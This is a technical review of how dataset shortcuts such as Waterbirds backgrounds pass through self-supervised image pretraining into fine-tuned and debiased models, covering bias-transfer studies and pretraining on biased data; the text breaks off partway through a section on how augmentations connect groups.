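# Does self-supervised pretraining carry dataset bias into debiased models?

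## What self-supervised pretraining, shortcuts and debiasing are

Self-supervised pretraining means training a neural network on unlabelled data, with a target that comes from the data itself. For example, the network might match two crops of the same photograph or predict a word missing from a sentence. Pretraining produces an encoder, the part of the network that turns an input into a vector of numbers called features. A classifier placed on top of the encoder can then learn a particular task, such as telling two kinds of bird apart, from fewer labelled examples than a network trained from scratch would need.

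Debiasing is any change to the data, the loss, the features or the classifier that aims to make a model rely less on cues that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Many debiasing methods now start from a self-supervised encoder. The encoder could help by supplying better features, or it could make debiasing fail by introducing biases that the debiasing step doesn't address.

### Shortcuts and groups

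Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe networks that recognise cows well until a cow stands somewhere other than grassland. Grass is then a shortcut: a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is no part of what the label means. An ordinary test set will not reveal the problem, because it comes from the same source as the training set and shows the same cows on the same grass. The correlation in the data between label and shortcut is a dataset bias. (People also use "dataset bias" for the underrepresentation of some groups of people, or for stereotypes in text, which are different things.)

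Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to study shortcuts under controlled conditions. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, using ocean or lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. Gulls, pelicans, mallards and similar species count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so a model can use the background as a shortcut for predicting the label, which is the type of bird.

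A group is the set of examples that share a label and a shortcut value, so Waterbirds has four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) calls an example bias-aligned if a rule based on the shortcut alone would classify it correctly, and bias-conflicting if the rule would misclassify it. A duck on a lake is bias-aligned, and a duck in a bamboo forest is bias-conflicting.

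Suppose that a classifier gets the following results on 1,000 test images. The figures are invented.

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land (bias-aligned) | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| Landbird on water (bias-conflicting) | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Waterbird on land (bias-conflicting) | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Waterbird on water (bias-aligned) | 240 | 228 | 95% |

Average accuracy is the share of all images the model classifies correctly, here 963 out of 1,000, or 96.3%. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, here 50%. A classifier that used only the background would still get 940 images right, for an average accuracy of 94%, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. Sagawa and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained a standard image network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on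 the worst group.

Only some correlations do this kind of damage. Nam and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that 99% of the training images had the colour typical of their digit, and tested on images without the correlation. A network trained to name the digit reached 50.3% accuracy, against 96.4% after training on unbiased data. A network trained to name the colour instead, with the digit as the potential shortcut, scored 99.97%. They argue that a correlation does harm when the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended features, and they observed that networks first fit the examples that follow the correlation. This is one reason to care about pretraining, which changes the features a network has when labelled training begins.

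### How the main pretraining objectives work

A pretraining objective is the loss that pretraining minimises. Contrastive objectives make an encoder match two altered versions of one image among many others. In SimCLR, the method of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, the program takes a batch of N images and makes two "views" of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder and a small extra network, which the researchers discard afterwards, turn each view into a vector z. For two views i and j of the same image the loss is

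$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, τ is a constant called the temperature, and the sum runs over all the other views in the batch. The loss is low when the two views lie close together and far from the remaining 2(N−1), the "negatives". SimCLR needs large batches to have enough of them. MoCo, from He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, gets round this by keeping a queue of encoded images from earlier batches. A second copy of the encoder produces the vectors in the queue, and it changes slowly: after each step its weights become 99.9% of their old value plus 0.1% of the main encoder's.

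Other methods match views without negatives, so they need another way to prevent collapse, in which the encoder matches views perfectly by giving the same output for every image. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, showed that SimSiam avoids collapse with a "stop-gradient". A small prediction network transforms the output for one view to match the output for the other, which the training step treats as a constant. Without the stop-gradient, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the features fell from 67.7% to 0.1%, which is chance for a thousand classes. DINO, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), uses self-distillation. A "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network with the same architecture, whose weights are a moving average of the student's past weights. The student processes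 both small and large crops, but the teacher processes only large ones, so the student must learn to predict the teacher's output for most of the picture from a small part of it.

Masked reconstruction does not compare views. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, divide an image into 196 patches, remove 75% of them at random and run the encoder on the 49 that remain. A smaller network, the decoder, then predicts the pixels of the missing patches. The loss is the mean squared error on those patches, and each one counts equally, whether it showed feathers or sea. The high proportion matters because images are redundant, and with only a few patches missing, a network could fill the gaps by extending nearby lines and textures.

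Image-text matching, best known from OpenAI's CLIP (2021), uses pictures and captions from the web. One encoder processes the pictures and another the captions, and a contrastive loss pulls each picture towards its own caption and away from the other captions in the batch. CLIP is self-supervised only in a loose sense, because people wrote the captions. Nobody labelled the images for a fixed task, but a caption such as "mallard on a pond" names both the bird and the pond.

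Language models are usually pretrained to predict words. BERT, a language encoder from Google, learns by filling in hidden words, typically 15% of a passage, from the words on both sides. GPT models predict each next word from the words before it. Text datasets can also contain shortcuts. In natural language inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, Sagawa and colleagues use the known correlation between words such as "never" and the label "contradiction".

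### Three ways to use an encoder

The method that takes the least compute is to freeze the encoder's weights and train only a linear classifier on top, using the labelled data. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the features for each class. It cannot recover information the encoder did not keep, and if the labelled data are biased, it can put most of its weight on background features.

Last-layer retraining changes those weights directly. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first train a whole network on the biased data as usual. They then replace its final linear layer with a new one fitted on a small set in which all groups are the same size. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% without changing the encoder.

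Full fine-tuning updates all the pretrained weights during labelled training. This can overwrite more of what the encoder learned in pretraining, but it can also introduce more of the labelled dataset's own bias. The choice between the three can change how good an encoder looks. In He and colleagues' masked-autoencoder experiments, a linear classifier on frozen features reached 73.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while full fine-tuning of the same encoder reached 84.9%. They attribute part of the gap to the last layers of an autoencoder, which specialise in reconstructing pixels and are less relevant to recognition. A finding about frozen encoders may therefore not hold for fine-tuned ones.

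### The main families of debiasing methods

Reweighting and group-robust training use a group label for every training example. The simplest version samples equally from all groups. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), as Sagawa and colleagues implement it, repeatedly shifts weight during training towards the groups with the highest loss.

Another family of methods doesn't use group labels in training, and instead uses a biased model's errors to identify likely bias-conflicting examples. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary model, then trains again with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong. Learning from Failure trains a biased and a debiased network at the same time. It trains the biased network with a loss that reinforces its easy predictions, and weights each example for the debiased network by L<sub>B</sub>/(L<sub>B</sub> + L<sub>D</sub>), where L<sub>B</sub>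 and L<sub>D</sub> are the biased and debiased networks' losses on that example.

Feature-editing methods change the vector that the encoder outputs. A typical method trains a linear probe to predict the background from the features. A linear probe is a linear classifier that tests whether some information is readable in the features. The method then deletes the direction that the probe relied on, and repeats the process until new probes do no better than guessing.

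Debiasing can produce large gains on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% for ordinary training with tuned settings, 88.0% for equal sampling of the groups and 91.4% for group DRO. Kirichenko and colleagues list 86.7% for Just Train Twice. Group DRO did much better when strong regularisation or early stopping kept the network from fitting its training set perfectly. Without them, it gained nothing on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where gender is the shortcut for hair colour. Kirichenko and colleagues also point out that methods that need no group labels for training have usually needed them for choosing settings. All of these Waterbirds results start from an encoder pretrained with ImageNet's labels, so they don't show the effect of self-supervised pretraining.

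### What one might expect from pretraining without labels

Self-supervised pretraining might avoid shortcuts because it doesn't use the task's labels. Geirhos and colleagues explain that a model trained with labels needs only features that are sufficient to separate the classes in the dataset. If water in the background separates most waterbirds from most landbirds, the model has little pressure to represent bills and feet. Pretraining without the labels doesn't directly expose the model to the correlation between label and shortcut. The pretraining task is also harder. At its largest batch size, SimCLR must distinguish one matching view from 16,382 negatives, and an encoder that keeps many features of a picture should do better at that. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, cite evidence that self-supervised methods are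 generally more robust than supervised ones when the test data differ from the training data, though large differences still affect them. *Generalization of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Protein Localization Across Microscopy Domains* (2026) goes further and describes DINO as a framework for training "an unbiased feature extractor".

The absence of labels is also a reason to expect pretraining to pick up dataset bias, because nothing in the objective favours the bird over the water. Two crops of a gull at sea may share little except the sea, and there are theoretical reasons to think that view matching can favour such a cue. If the model is pretrained on Waterbirds itself, duck shapes and water texture still occur together in the images, even without labels. Captions further weaken the argument that pretraining without labels avoids bias, since they can name both the bird and its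 surroundings.

Larger and more varied datasets have their own correlations. Kaiming He and colleagues pretrained MoCo on about a billion Instagram images from some 1,500 hashtags. Geirhos and colleagues argue that shortcut opportunities do not disappear as datasets grow. The pretraining tasks can also have shortcuts. Chen and colleagues found that a crop's colour histogram is enough to identify the image it came from, and they conjecture that this is why SimCLR learns poor features from cropping without colour distortion. In MoCo, a normalisation step that mixes information between the images in a batch apparently let the network find matches without learning useful features, until the researchers shuffled the images.

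Both expectations can hold for the same encoder, because a vector with hundreds of entries can represent the bird and the water. Tsirigotis and colleagues rely on this when they use a linear classifier on a frozen self-supervised encoder to get information about the bias, and initialize the debiased model from the same encoder.

### Presence, use and cause

Three questions about a shortcut are easy to confuse. The first is whether the features encode it, for instance whether a linear probe can tell a land background from a water one. The second is whether the classifier uses it, so that its prediction changes when the background changes and the bird does not. The third is whether pretraining caused that use, or whether the model would have learned to rely on the background from any starting weights.

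A model's features can contain information that its classifier makes little use of, so evidence about one can mislead about the other. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no bias-conflicting examples. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the normal test images, but it reached 94% on the same birds against plain grey. The network had learned features of the birds, but the background outweighed them in the normal images. Last-layer retraining leaves the encoder unchanged, so the features keep any information they had about the background, yet the new classifier does well on the groups where the background misleads. A probe that finds the background in a debiased model's features is therefore weak evidence that the model still relies on it, and checking whether it does requires tests on the model's answers.

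Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with a simple handwritten digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit always agreed with the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Labelled data alone can therefore produce complete reliance on a shortcut, so a fine-tuned model's dependence on backgrounds is not enough to show that its encoder is the cause. Testing that requires changing only the pretraining, while keeping the labelled data, fine-tuning and debiasing method the same, and checking whether worst-group accuracy changes.

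## Biases followed from pretrained image models into fine-tuned ones

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, compared fine-tuned models that differed only in their pretraining. They found that biases from pretraining often persist, sometimes even after fine-tuning on balanced data, and called this bias transfer. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, agreed that biases can persist, but found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data remove most of the bias. Much of the difference between these findings comes from what the fine-tuning data contain and how far training moves the encoder's weights, although neither factor explains one of Salman and colleagues' results.

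Salman and colleagues pretrained all their models with labels. Wang and Russakovsky also used labels to pretrain the biased and less biased models they compared. They used the self-supervised encoders MoCo and SimCLR only in later experiments on the fine-tuning data. Neither study directly tests whether a bias learned without labels carries over.

### Why fine-tuning can leave a bias in place

Salman and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain how a bias could survive. The classifier turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability with the logistic function σ. Let w<sub>0</sub> be the weights after pretraining. Fine-tuning uses n labelled examples, where each input x<sub>i</sub> is a vector of d numbers, each label y<sub>i</sub> is 0 or 1, and n is smaller than d. The logistic loss on one example is

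$$\ell_i(w) = -y_i \log \sigma(w^\top x_i) - (1-y_i)\log\left(1-\sigma(w^\top x_i)\right)$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla \ell_i(w) = \left(\sigma(w^\top x_i) - y_i\right) x_i .$$

The bracket is a single number, the model's error on that example. A gradient step therefore changes the weights by a multiple of x<sub>i</sub>, or by a sum of such multiples for a batch. After any number of steps t, the weights are

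$$w_t = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i x_i$$

for some numbers a<sub>i</sub>. Fine-tuning can only move the weights within the span of the inputs, which is the set of vectors one can build by scaling and adding them. Because n is smaller than d, the span leaves out some directions. If v is a direction at right angles to every x<sub>i</sub>, then

$$w_t^\top v = w_0^\top v + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i x_i^\top v = w_0^\top v .$$

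The classifier responds to v exactly as strongly as it did before, however long fine-tuning lasts.

Suppose, for example, that a classifier for dogs and cats has three inputs: ear shape, snout length and whether there is a yellow square in the corner. Pretraining has given them weights of 1, 1 and 4. If none of the fine-tuning images has a square, the third input is always zero, so its weight stays at 4. Adding a square to a new picture then multiplies the odds of "dog" by about 55 (e^4). If half the fine-tuning images of each animal had a square, the weight would cause large errors on the cats with squares, and the gradient steps for those images would lower it.

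Unlike this example, real training often uses weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step and would slowly reduce the square's weight too. Image networks also aren't linear. A convolutional filter responds to a small patch of an image, and a modest number of photographs contains enough different patches to cover every direction in which the filter can respond. Fine-tuning on data without the cue therefore doesn't guarantee that such a network keeps its bias, but it doesn't specifically train the network to remove it either.

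### A yellow square on ImageNet dogs

Salman and colleagues tested the example by pretraining a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on a version of ImageNet in which some images from the 118 dog classes had a yellow square. They left the labels unchanged, so the square became a shortcut for "dog". They then adapted the network to other datasets without the square, including images of birds, cars, aircraft, food and flowers.

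Their measure comes from research on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a trigger in the training data to control a model's later predictions. For a classifier C and an operation T that adds the square to an image x with the label y, the attack success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[\,C(T(x)) \neq y \mid C(x) = y\,\right].$$

This rate is the probability that adding the square makes the model misclassify an image it had classified correctly. If a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly without the square and misclassifies 200 of those 800 with it, the rate is 25%. The square can hide part of the object, so even a model pretrained on clean images can have a rate above zero. The evidence of bias transfer is therefore the difference between the rate after biased pretraining and the rate after clean pretraining.

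With a frozen encoder, the rate was consistently higher after biased pretraining. The new final layer started from random weights and never received an image with a square during training, so the sensitivity must have come from the encoder's features. Full fine-tuning reduced the effect but did not remove it, although this result is less general than the one for frozen encoders. The researchers repeated the test with several other architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The bias again transferred with frozen encoders, but after full fine-tuning, every other architecture seemed more robust than the ResNet-18 they used for their main results.

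They also varied how many dog images had a square. More squares made the pretrained model more sensitive to them, but there was no clear relation between the number of squares and the bias after adaptation. The bias transferred even when only a small share of the pretraining images had the square. The measured bias of a pretrained model may therefore be a poor guide to how much of that bias will reach a later task.

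The researchers then balanced the fine-tuning data by adding squares uniformly across the classes, so that the square no longer predicted any label. This removed the bias with full fine-tuning, but did not fully remove it with a frozen encoder. A likely reason is that the square changes some of the features that help identify the object. A new final layer can give those features less weight, but doing so lowers accuracy. Full fine-tuning can instead change how the encoder responds to the square.

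### Biases from people, faces and tennis balls

A yellow square is an artificial shortcut, so Salman and colleagues also tested correlations between things that appear together in ordinary photographs. In one experiment, they pretrained a model to tell dogs from cats using images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. People appeared in all the dog images and none of the cat images. The researchers pretrained a comparison model on images without people. Fine-tuning used 485 cats and 485 dogs, again without people. The model with biased pretraining remained highly sensitive to the presence of people, both with a frozen encoder and after full fine-tuning. As in the linear example, the fine-tuning images contained nothing to correct the association.

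Fine-tuning had more opportunity to correct the bias in the CelebA test, where models classified celebrity faces as old or young. The biased pretraining set had 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women, but only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. A control model was pretrained on 2,500 faces from each of these four groups. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 10,000 other faces, half old and half young, in three versions: women only, 80% women, and equal numbers of women and men. Age was not correlated with gender in the two versions that included men.

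In every version, the model with biased pretraining remained more sensitive to gender than the control, whether the encoder was frozen or, according to the appendix, fully fine-tuned. The main text and the appendix disagree about which version one of the plots shows, but the appendix reports the same direction for all three. Full fine-tuning on balanced data therefore did not fully remove the reliance on gender, although it had removed the reliance on the yellow square.

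In these experiments, Salman and colleagues planted or strengthened the correlation themselves, but their last test used biases that ordinary ImageNet models already have. Adding a yellow circle to an image makes such a model more likely to predict "tennis ball", and adding a chain pattern makes it more likely to predict "chainlink fence". CIFAR-10 has neither class. Yet when they fine-tuned an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10 and put the same patterns on the test images, its predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes, both with a frozen encoder and after full fine-tuning. The predictions of a network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch remained spread almost evenly over the classes. They found similar effects on several other datasets, including photographs of birds, and with a hat as the added pattern.

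Fine-tuning on a large dataset, such as CIFAR-10 with its 50,000 training images, does not remove a bias if the cue never appears in the data. The comparison with training from scratch is good evidence that pretraining caused the sensitivity, but weaker evidence about which part of pretraining was responsible, because only one model was trained on ImageNet. Testing whether the tennis balls were responsible would require a second model pretrained on ImageNet without them.

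### When a pretrained bias affects the new task

Wang and Russakovsky asked why pretrained bias matters for some tasks and not for others. They used a ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network, and always fine-tuned all its layers. Their biased model had learned to classify CelebA faces as male or female. Three control models had learned to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. The researchers fine-tuned each model to recognise 11 other attributes, with 1,024 images for each. They measured bias by the false-positive gap, which is the share of women without the attribute whom the model wrongly labels as having it, minus the same share for men.

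On seven of the 11 attributes, the model pretrained on gender was no more biased than the controls. On the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), it was more biased than every control. Full fine-tuning can therefore preserve a pretrained bias, but usually didn't in this setting.

They then looked for what set the four attributes apart. One factor was how strongly the attribute correlates with gender in the fine-tuning data. They measure this as the share of women among the people who have the attribute:

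$$\text{correlation level} = \frac{N(\text{women with the attribute})}{N(\text{women with the attribute}) + N(\text{men with the attribute})}$$

With equal numbers of men and women in the data, 50% means no correlation. At 80%, the attribute is strongly associated with women, and at 20% with men. Another factor was salience, or how easily a network learns gender compared with the attribute. To measure it, the researchers trained a network on images where gender and the attribute always coincided, then tested it on all four combinations of the two to see which it had learned better. For example, glasses are easier to learn than gender, and a slightly open mouth is harder.

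A regression on 22 observations included each of 11 attributes twice, once at its natural correlation with gender and once at 80%. Pretrained bias had more effect when the correlation was stronger (a coefficient of 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 3.85) and when gender was easier to learn than the attribute (1.30, from 0.27 to 2.34). The intervals are wide because there were so few attributes, so the directions of these effects are more reliable than their sizes. The directions make sense, because if gender predicts the label in the new data and the real cue is hard to learn, replacing the gender features the model already has would do little to reduce training error.

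More fine-tuning data also closed the gap between the gender-pretrained model and the control. This took about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags, which are less salient and more correlated with gender. With few images, a network trained from scratch was less biased than either pretrained model but much less accurate, and its accuracy caught up only with the full training set of about 130,000.

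More fine-tuning data did not always reduce the pretrained bias. In another experiment, on COCO, Wang and Russakovsky selected images where objects strongly predicted people's gender. When they increased the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 10,000 of these images, the difference between the gender-pretrained model and the control grew. They suggest that the data were so skewed that the model kept benefiting from the shortcut. The convergence on CelebA therefore does not mean that any large dataset will overwrite a pretrained bias.

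### Changing the fine-tuning data

Wang and Russakovsky next tested whether they could remove a pretrained model's bias while keeping its accuracy. They compared MoCo, SimCLR, two networks pretrained with labels and a network trained from scratch. For eye bags, they set the correlation level in the test data to 20%, so that men made up four in five of the people with eye bags. They then changed the correlation only in the fine-tuning data.

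MoCo was the most accurate and the most biased of the models on this task. The table shows its results when the researchers changed the correlation by selecting different images, keeping the total at 1,024, and when they only reweighted the images they already had. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random face with eye bags than to a random one without.

| Correlation level in fine-tuning | AUC, new images | False-positive gap, new images | AUC, reweighting | False-positive gap, reweighting |
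|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (same as test data) | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

At the start, the model wrongly found eye bags in men more often than in women, by 46 percentage points. Moving to 30% with new images cut this gap by 41% with no loss of AUC to two decimal places. Moving to 40% cut it by 89% but lowered AUC by 0.03. Some of that drop may reflect the loss of a useful shortcut, because gender still predicts eye bags in the test data.

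Reweighting worked less well, reducing the gap by 24% at a correlation level of 30% and by 62% at 40%. This may be because reweighting makes the same few women with eye bags count for more, while new images add women who look different from one another. With only 128 fine-tuning images, reducing the bias required larger changes to the correlation.

These numbers show that the labelled data strongly influence how biased a fine-tuned MoCo model is. They don't show that MoCo's pretraining caused the initial gap, since the first row comes from fine-tuning on data that already had the correlation. Testing that would require a second MoCo encoder, pretrained on images with a different relation between gender and eye bags.

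The results on COCO were noisier but similar. For recognising chairs, a model pretrained on photographs of places had an AUC of 0.84 and a gap of −0.024, while MoCo had a lower AUC (0.81) and a smaller gap (−0.015). Fine-tuning the places model at a correlation level of 40% instead of 20% kept its AUC at 0.84 and reduced its gap to −0.002. Changing the fine-tuning data therefore worked better here than switching to the less biased pretrained model.

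Wang and Russakovsky found the same pattern for underrepresentation, where the problem is too few examples of one kind rather than a shortcut. They tested models on household objects from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world. The fine-tuning set had 128 images, 10% from Dollar Street and the rest from COCO, which mostly shows richer countries. A model pretrained on geographically diverse images had the right object among its top five guesses 13.1% of the time, against 8.4% for one pretrained on ImageNet. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20%, which meant replacing only about 13 images, brought the ImageNet model to 21.7%.

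### Whether freezing explains the disagreement

Wang and Russakovsky think their conclusions differ from Salman and colleagues' because the earlier study froze layers. A comparison of the experiments only partly supports this explanation. The first six rows of the table come from Salman and colleagues, and the last comes from Wang and Russakovsky.

| Experiment | Shortcut in the fine-tuning data | Weights trained | Effect of biased pretraining |
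|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | Absent | Last layer | Persists |
| Yellow square | Absent | All | Persists, but weaker |
| Yellow square | Present, unrelated to label | Last layer | Partly persists |
| Yellow square | Present, unrelated to label | All | Corrected |
| Dogs with people | Absent | Last layer or all | Persists |
| Age and gender | Present in mixed sets, unrelated to label | Last layer or all | Persists |
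| 11 face attributes | Present, often correlated with label | All | Persists for 4 of 11 |

The results with balanced yellow squares are the best evidence for the explanation, because the successful and failed runs differ only in which weights were trained. But many of the cases where bias persisted under full fine-tuning have a different cause. Their fine-tuning data had no squares, people or tennis balls, so no examples contradicted the shortcut. Wang and Russakovsky's data always included both men and women. The studies are compatible on this point, since one mostly covers fine-tuning data that lack the cue, and Wang and Russakovsky's covers data in which a practitioner can change how the cue relates to the label.

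The age experiment is harder to reconcile. Salman and colleagues trained all the weights on 10,000 faces, with equal numbers of young and old people of each gender, and some bias still persisted. Freezing can't explain this, and too little data probably can't either, since Wang and Russakovsky's models had converged by about 4,096 images on their most difficult attribute. The two studies apply different standards. Salman and colleagues test whether the biased model is still more sensitive to gender than a control, so a small difference counts as transfer. Wang and Russakovsky test whether the bias becomes small while accuracy stays high, and they would count a remaining gap of −0.05 as a success. They also searched for the best learning rate and weight decay, while Salman and colleagues list a single setting for the faces. Neither study tests whether this difference in training settings matters.

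A model can sometimes be debiased with its encoder frozen. Retraining only the last layer can work well when the features already separate the intended cue from the shortcut, and Wang and Russakovsky point out that the best-known CelebA results for this method used far more data than they did. *SWiFT* (2025), a study of bias mitigation that includes tests on chest X-rays, found that last-layer retraining generally gave better accuracy and less bias than several forms of full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on balanced data alone gave inconsistent results. Last-layer retraining did poorly in some cases, which the study attributes to features that did not capture the intended cue well or separate it from the bias.

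Fine-tuned encoders can also differ little from frozen ones. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) measured how far fine-tuning moves an encoder's weights in a task unrelated to bias, detecting shadows in overhead images. The study took one network, pretrained on ImageNet either with labels or with DINO, and fine-tuned it on 450 images at two learning rates. At the lower rate, the weights changed by 1.7% of their initial size in the encoder pretrained with labels and by 3.2% in the one pretrained with DINO. At ten times that rate, they changed by 22% and 38%. An encoder whose weights move by 2% still counts as fully fine-tuned, but it may keep most of its original biases. Studies that report "full fine-tuning" without a learning rate or a measure of weight change are therefore hard to compare.

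### Later tests on larger and self-supervised encoders

More recent studies test whether biases persist in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and in encoders pretrained on image-text pairs. Their results are mixed. None of the studies discussed here repeats Salman and colleagues' main comparison using two self-supervised encoders that differ in one natural correlation.

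Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied a transformer pretrained with labels on a large version of ImageNet. One attention head, a component that weights the patches of an image, often gave far more weight to the text in the corner of chest X-rays than to the lungs. In 123 of 200 images, the head's average attention to the corner was more than twice its attention to the centre, where the lungs are. After full fine-tuning on X-rays, this was still true for 121 of the 123.

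This is strong evidence that the head's behaviour persisted, but weak evidence that the classifier relied on it. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled the head in a classifier that others had fine-tuned for X-rays, 5% of predictions changed, and predictions for images with the corner behaviour were no more likely to change than the rest. Disabling three such heads changed 10% of predictions, again with no difference between the two sets of images. They argue that the network must store the same information elsewhere. The classifier may instead make little use of the text, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The fine-tuning used a very low learning rate, 0.00002 at the top of the network and 15% less with each layer further down. Given the results of *ShadowTransfer*, the head may have persisted partly because its weights hardly changed.

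For CLIP, the most systematic test found no reliable bias transfer, even though the encoders were frozen. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) measured social bias in CLIP models as unequal performance across groups of people or associations between groups and descriptions. They chose ten models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias, and connected each to the same frozen language model, training only a small network between the two. They then tested the combined systems on answering questions about images and writing captions. If bias transferred in proportion to its strength, the most biased encoders should have produced the most biased systems.

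Ramos and colleagues calculated 28 rank correlations between bias before and after this training. The strongest was 0.61, and none was statistically significant. They attribute this to convergence between the models. The average similarity between the models' representations rose from 0.940 to 0.994, which suggests that training to fit one language model made the image features more alike. The finding is useful for choosing between CLIP models, but it doesn't show that pretraining bias has no effect. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate relation. If all ten encoders share a bias and pass it on, rank correlations would not detect it.

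Their results are also a reason for caution about any single measure of pretrained bias. The CLIP model with the fourth-lowest gender bias over the whole test set was the most biased of all 29 candidates on pictures with guitars. A correlation between bias before and after fine-tuning can therefore depend on which images researchers use to measure bias, and an encoder with a low overall score may still be biased on the images that matter for a particular task.

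Other evidence suggests that an image encoder can contribute to a larger system's shortcuts. *SpurLens* (2025) tested Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, and compared its accuracy when shortcut cues, such as an object's typical surroundings, were strong and when they were weak. Linear classifiers trained only on the image encoder's features had accuracy gaps about as large as the full model's. The encoder is therefore a plausible source of the full model's gap, but the classifiers could also have learned the shortcut from their own labelled examples.

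A deliberately planted bias can survive fine-tuning. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) reports that a trigger implanted in a CLIP encoder still worked about 94% of the time after fine-tuning on 30,000 clean images. This agrees with Salman and colleagues' result for fine-tuning data without the yellow square. However, attackers optimise triggers to survive, so the figure is not an estimate for accidental correlations.

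Debiasing often works better when it updates more weights, but not always. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA for reducing gender stereotypes about traits, skills and occupations. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Full fine-tuning generally reduced bias more, but it also lowered performance more. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, however, both methods increased bias, and full fine-tuning increased it more.

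Position in the image is another cue that an encoder can contain without making the final model more biased. *What DINO saw* (2026) used linear probes to predict a patch's location from its features, and found stronger and more widespread position signals in self-supervised models. A probe trained on one microscope image also worked to some extent on others. Location can be a shortcut if, for example, photographers usually put the object in the centre, but it can also be part of the task, as in a dataset of house numbers where the model has to name the middle digit and ignore its neighbours.

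In *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025) measured how much models use position information. A vision transformer adds a vector called a position embedding to each patch. They estimated how much these vectors (φ<sub>P</sub>) and the image itself (φ<sub>I</sub>) contribute to a prediction, and calculated φ<sub>P</sub>/(φ<sub>P</sub> + φ<sub>I</sub>). A small transformer pretrained on ImageNet scored about 0.2, so it had learned some reliance on position. But after fine-tuning on other datasets, pretrained models relied on position slightly less than models trained from scratch. They suggest that a pretrained model may have difficulty readjusting to the positions that matter in the new data. They trained each model only once, so the small difference could be noise, but these results show no sign that pretraining made the final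 models more dependent on position.

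## Self-supervised pretraining on the biased dataset itself

Bias can also enter an encoder without transfer between datasets if researchers pretrain it without labels on the same biased images they will use for the task. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *Views Can Be Deceiving* with SimSiam, the view-matching method that needs no negatives. In their main experiments, they trained the encoders from random weights, so no earlier dataset could have supplied the bias.

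They used five datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, coloured digits, MetaShift (photographs of cats and dogs in different surroundings) and a version of CIFAR-10 with an artificial shortcut. They pretrained an encoder on the unbalanced training images, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on a balanced subset made by discarding examples from the larger groups. Because the shortcut doesn't predict the label in that subset, a classifier that still fails on one group probably fails because of the encoder's features.

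Hamidieh and colleagues argue that ordinary image augmentations can make an encoder arrange images by shortcut features, even if every group is equally common.

### How augmentations connect groups

Suppose an encoder is learning to match views of a photograph of a gull at sea. A tight crop and a colour change may leave the bird unrecognisable but the sea obvious, so that view could just as well have come from a photograph of a landbird at sea. Learning to match it to another view of the gull therefore also moves the encoder's representations of waterbirds and landbirds at sea closer together. A crop that shows only the gull's head could instead have come from a photograph of a gull in a forest, so matching it moves the representations of waterbirds on different backgrounds closer together.

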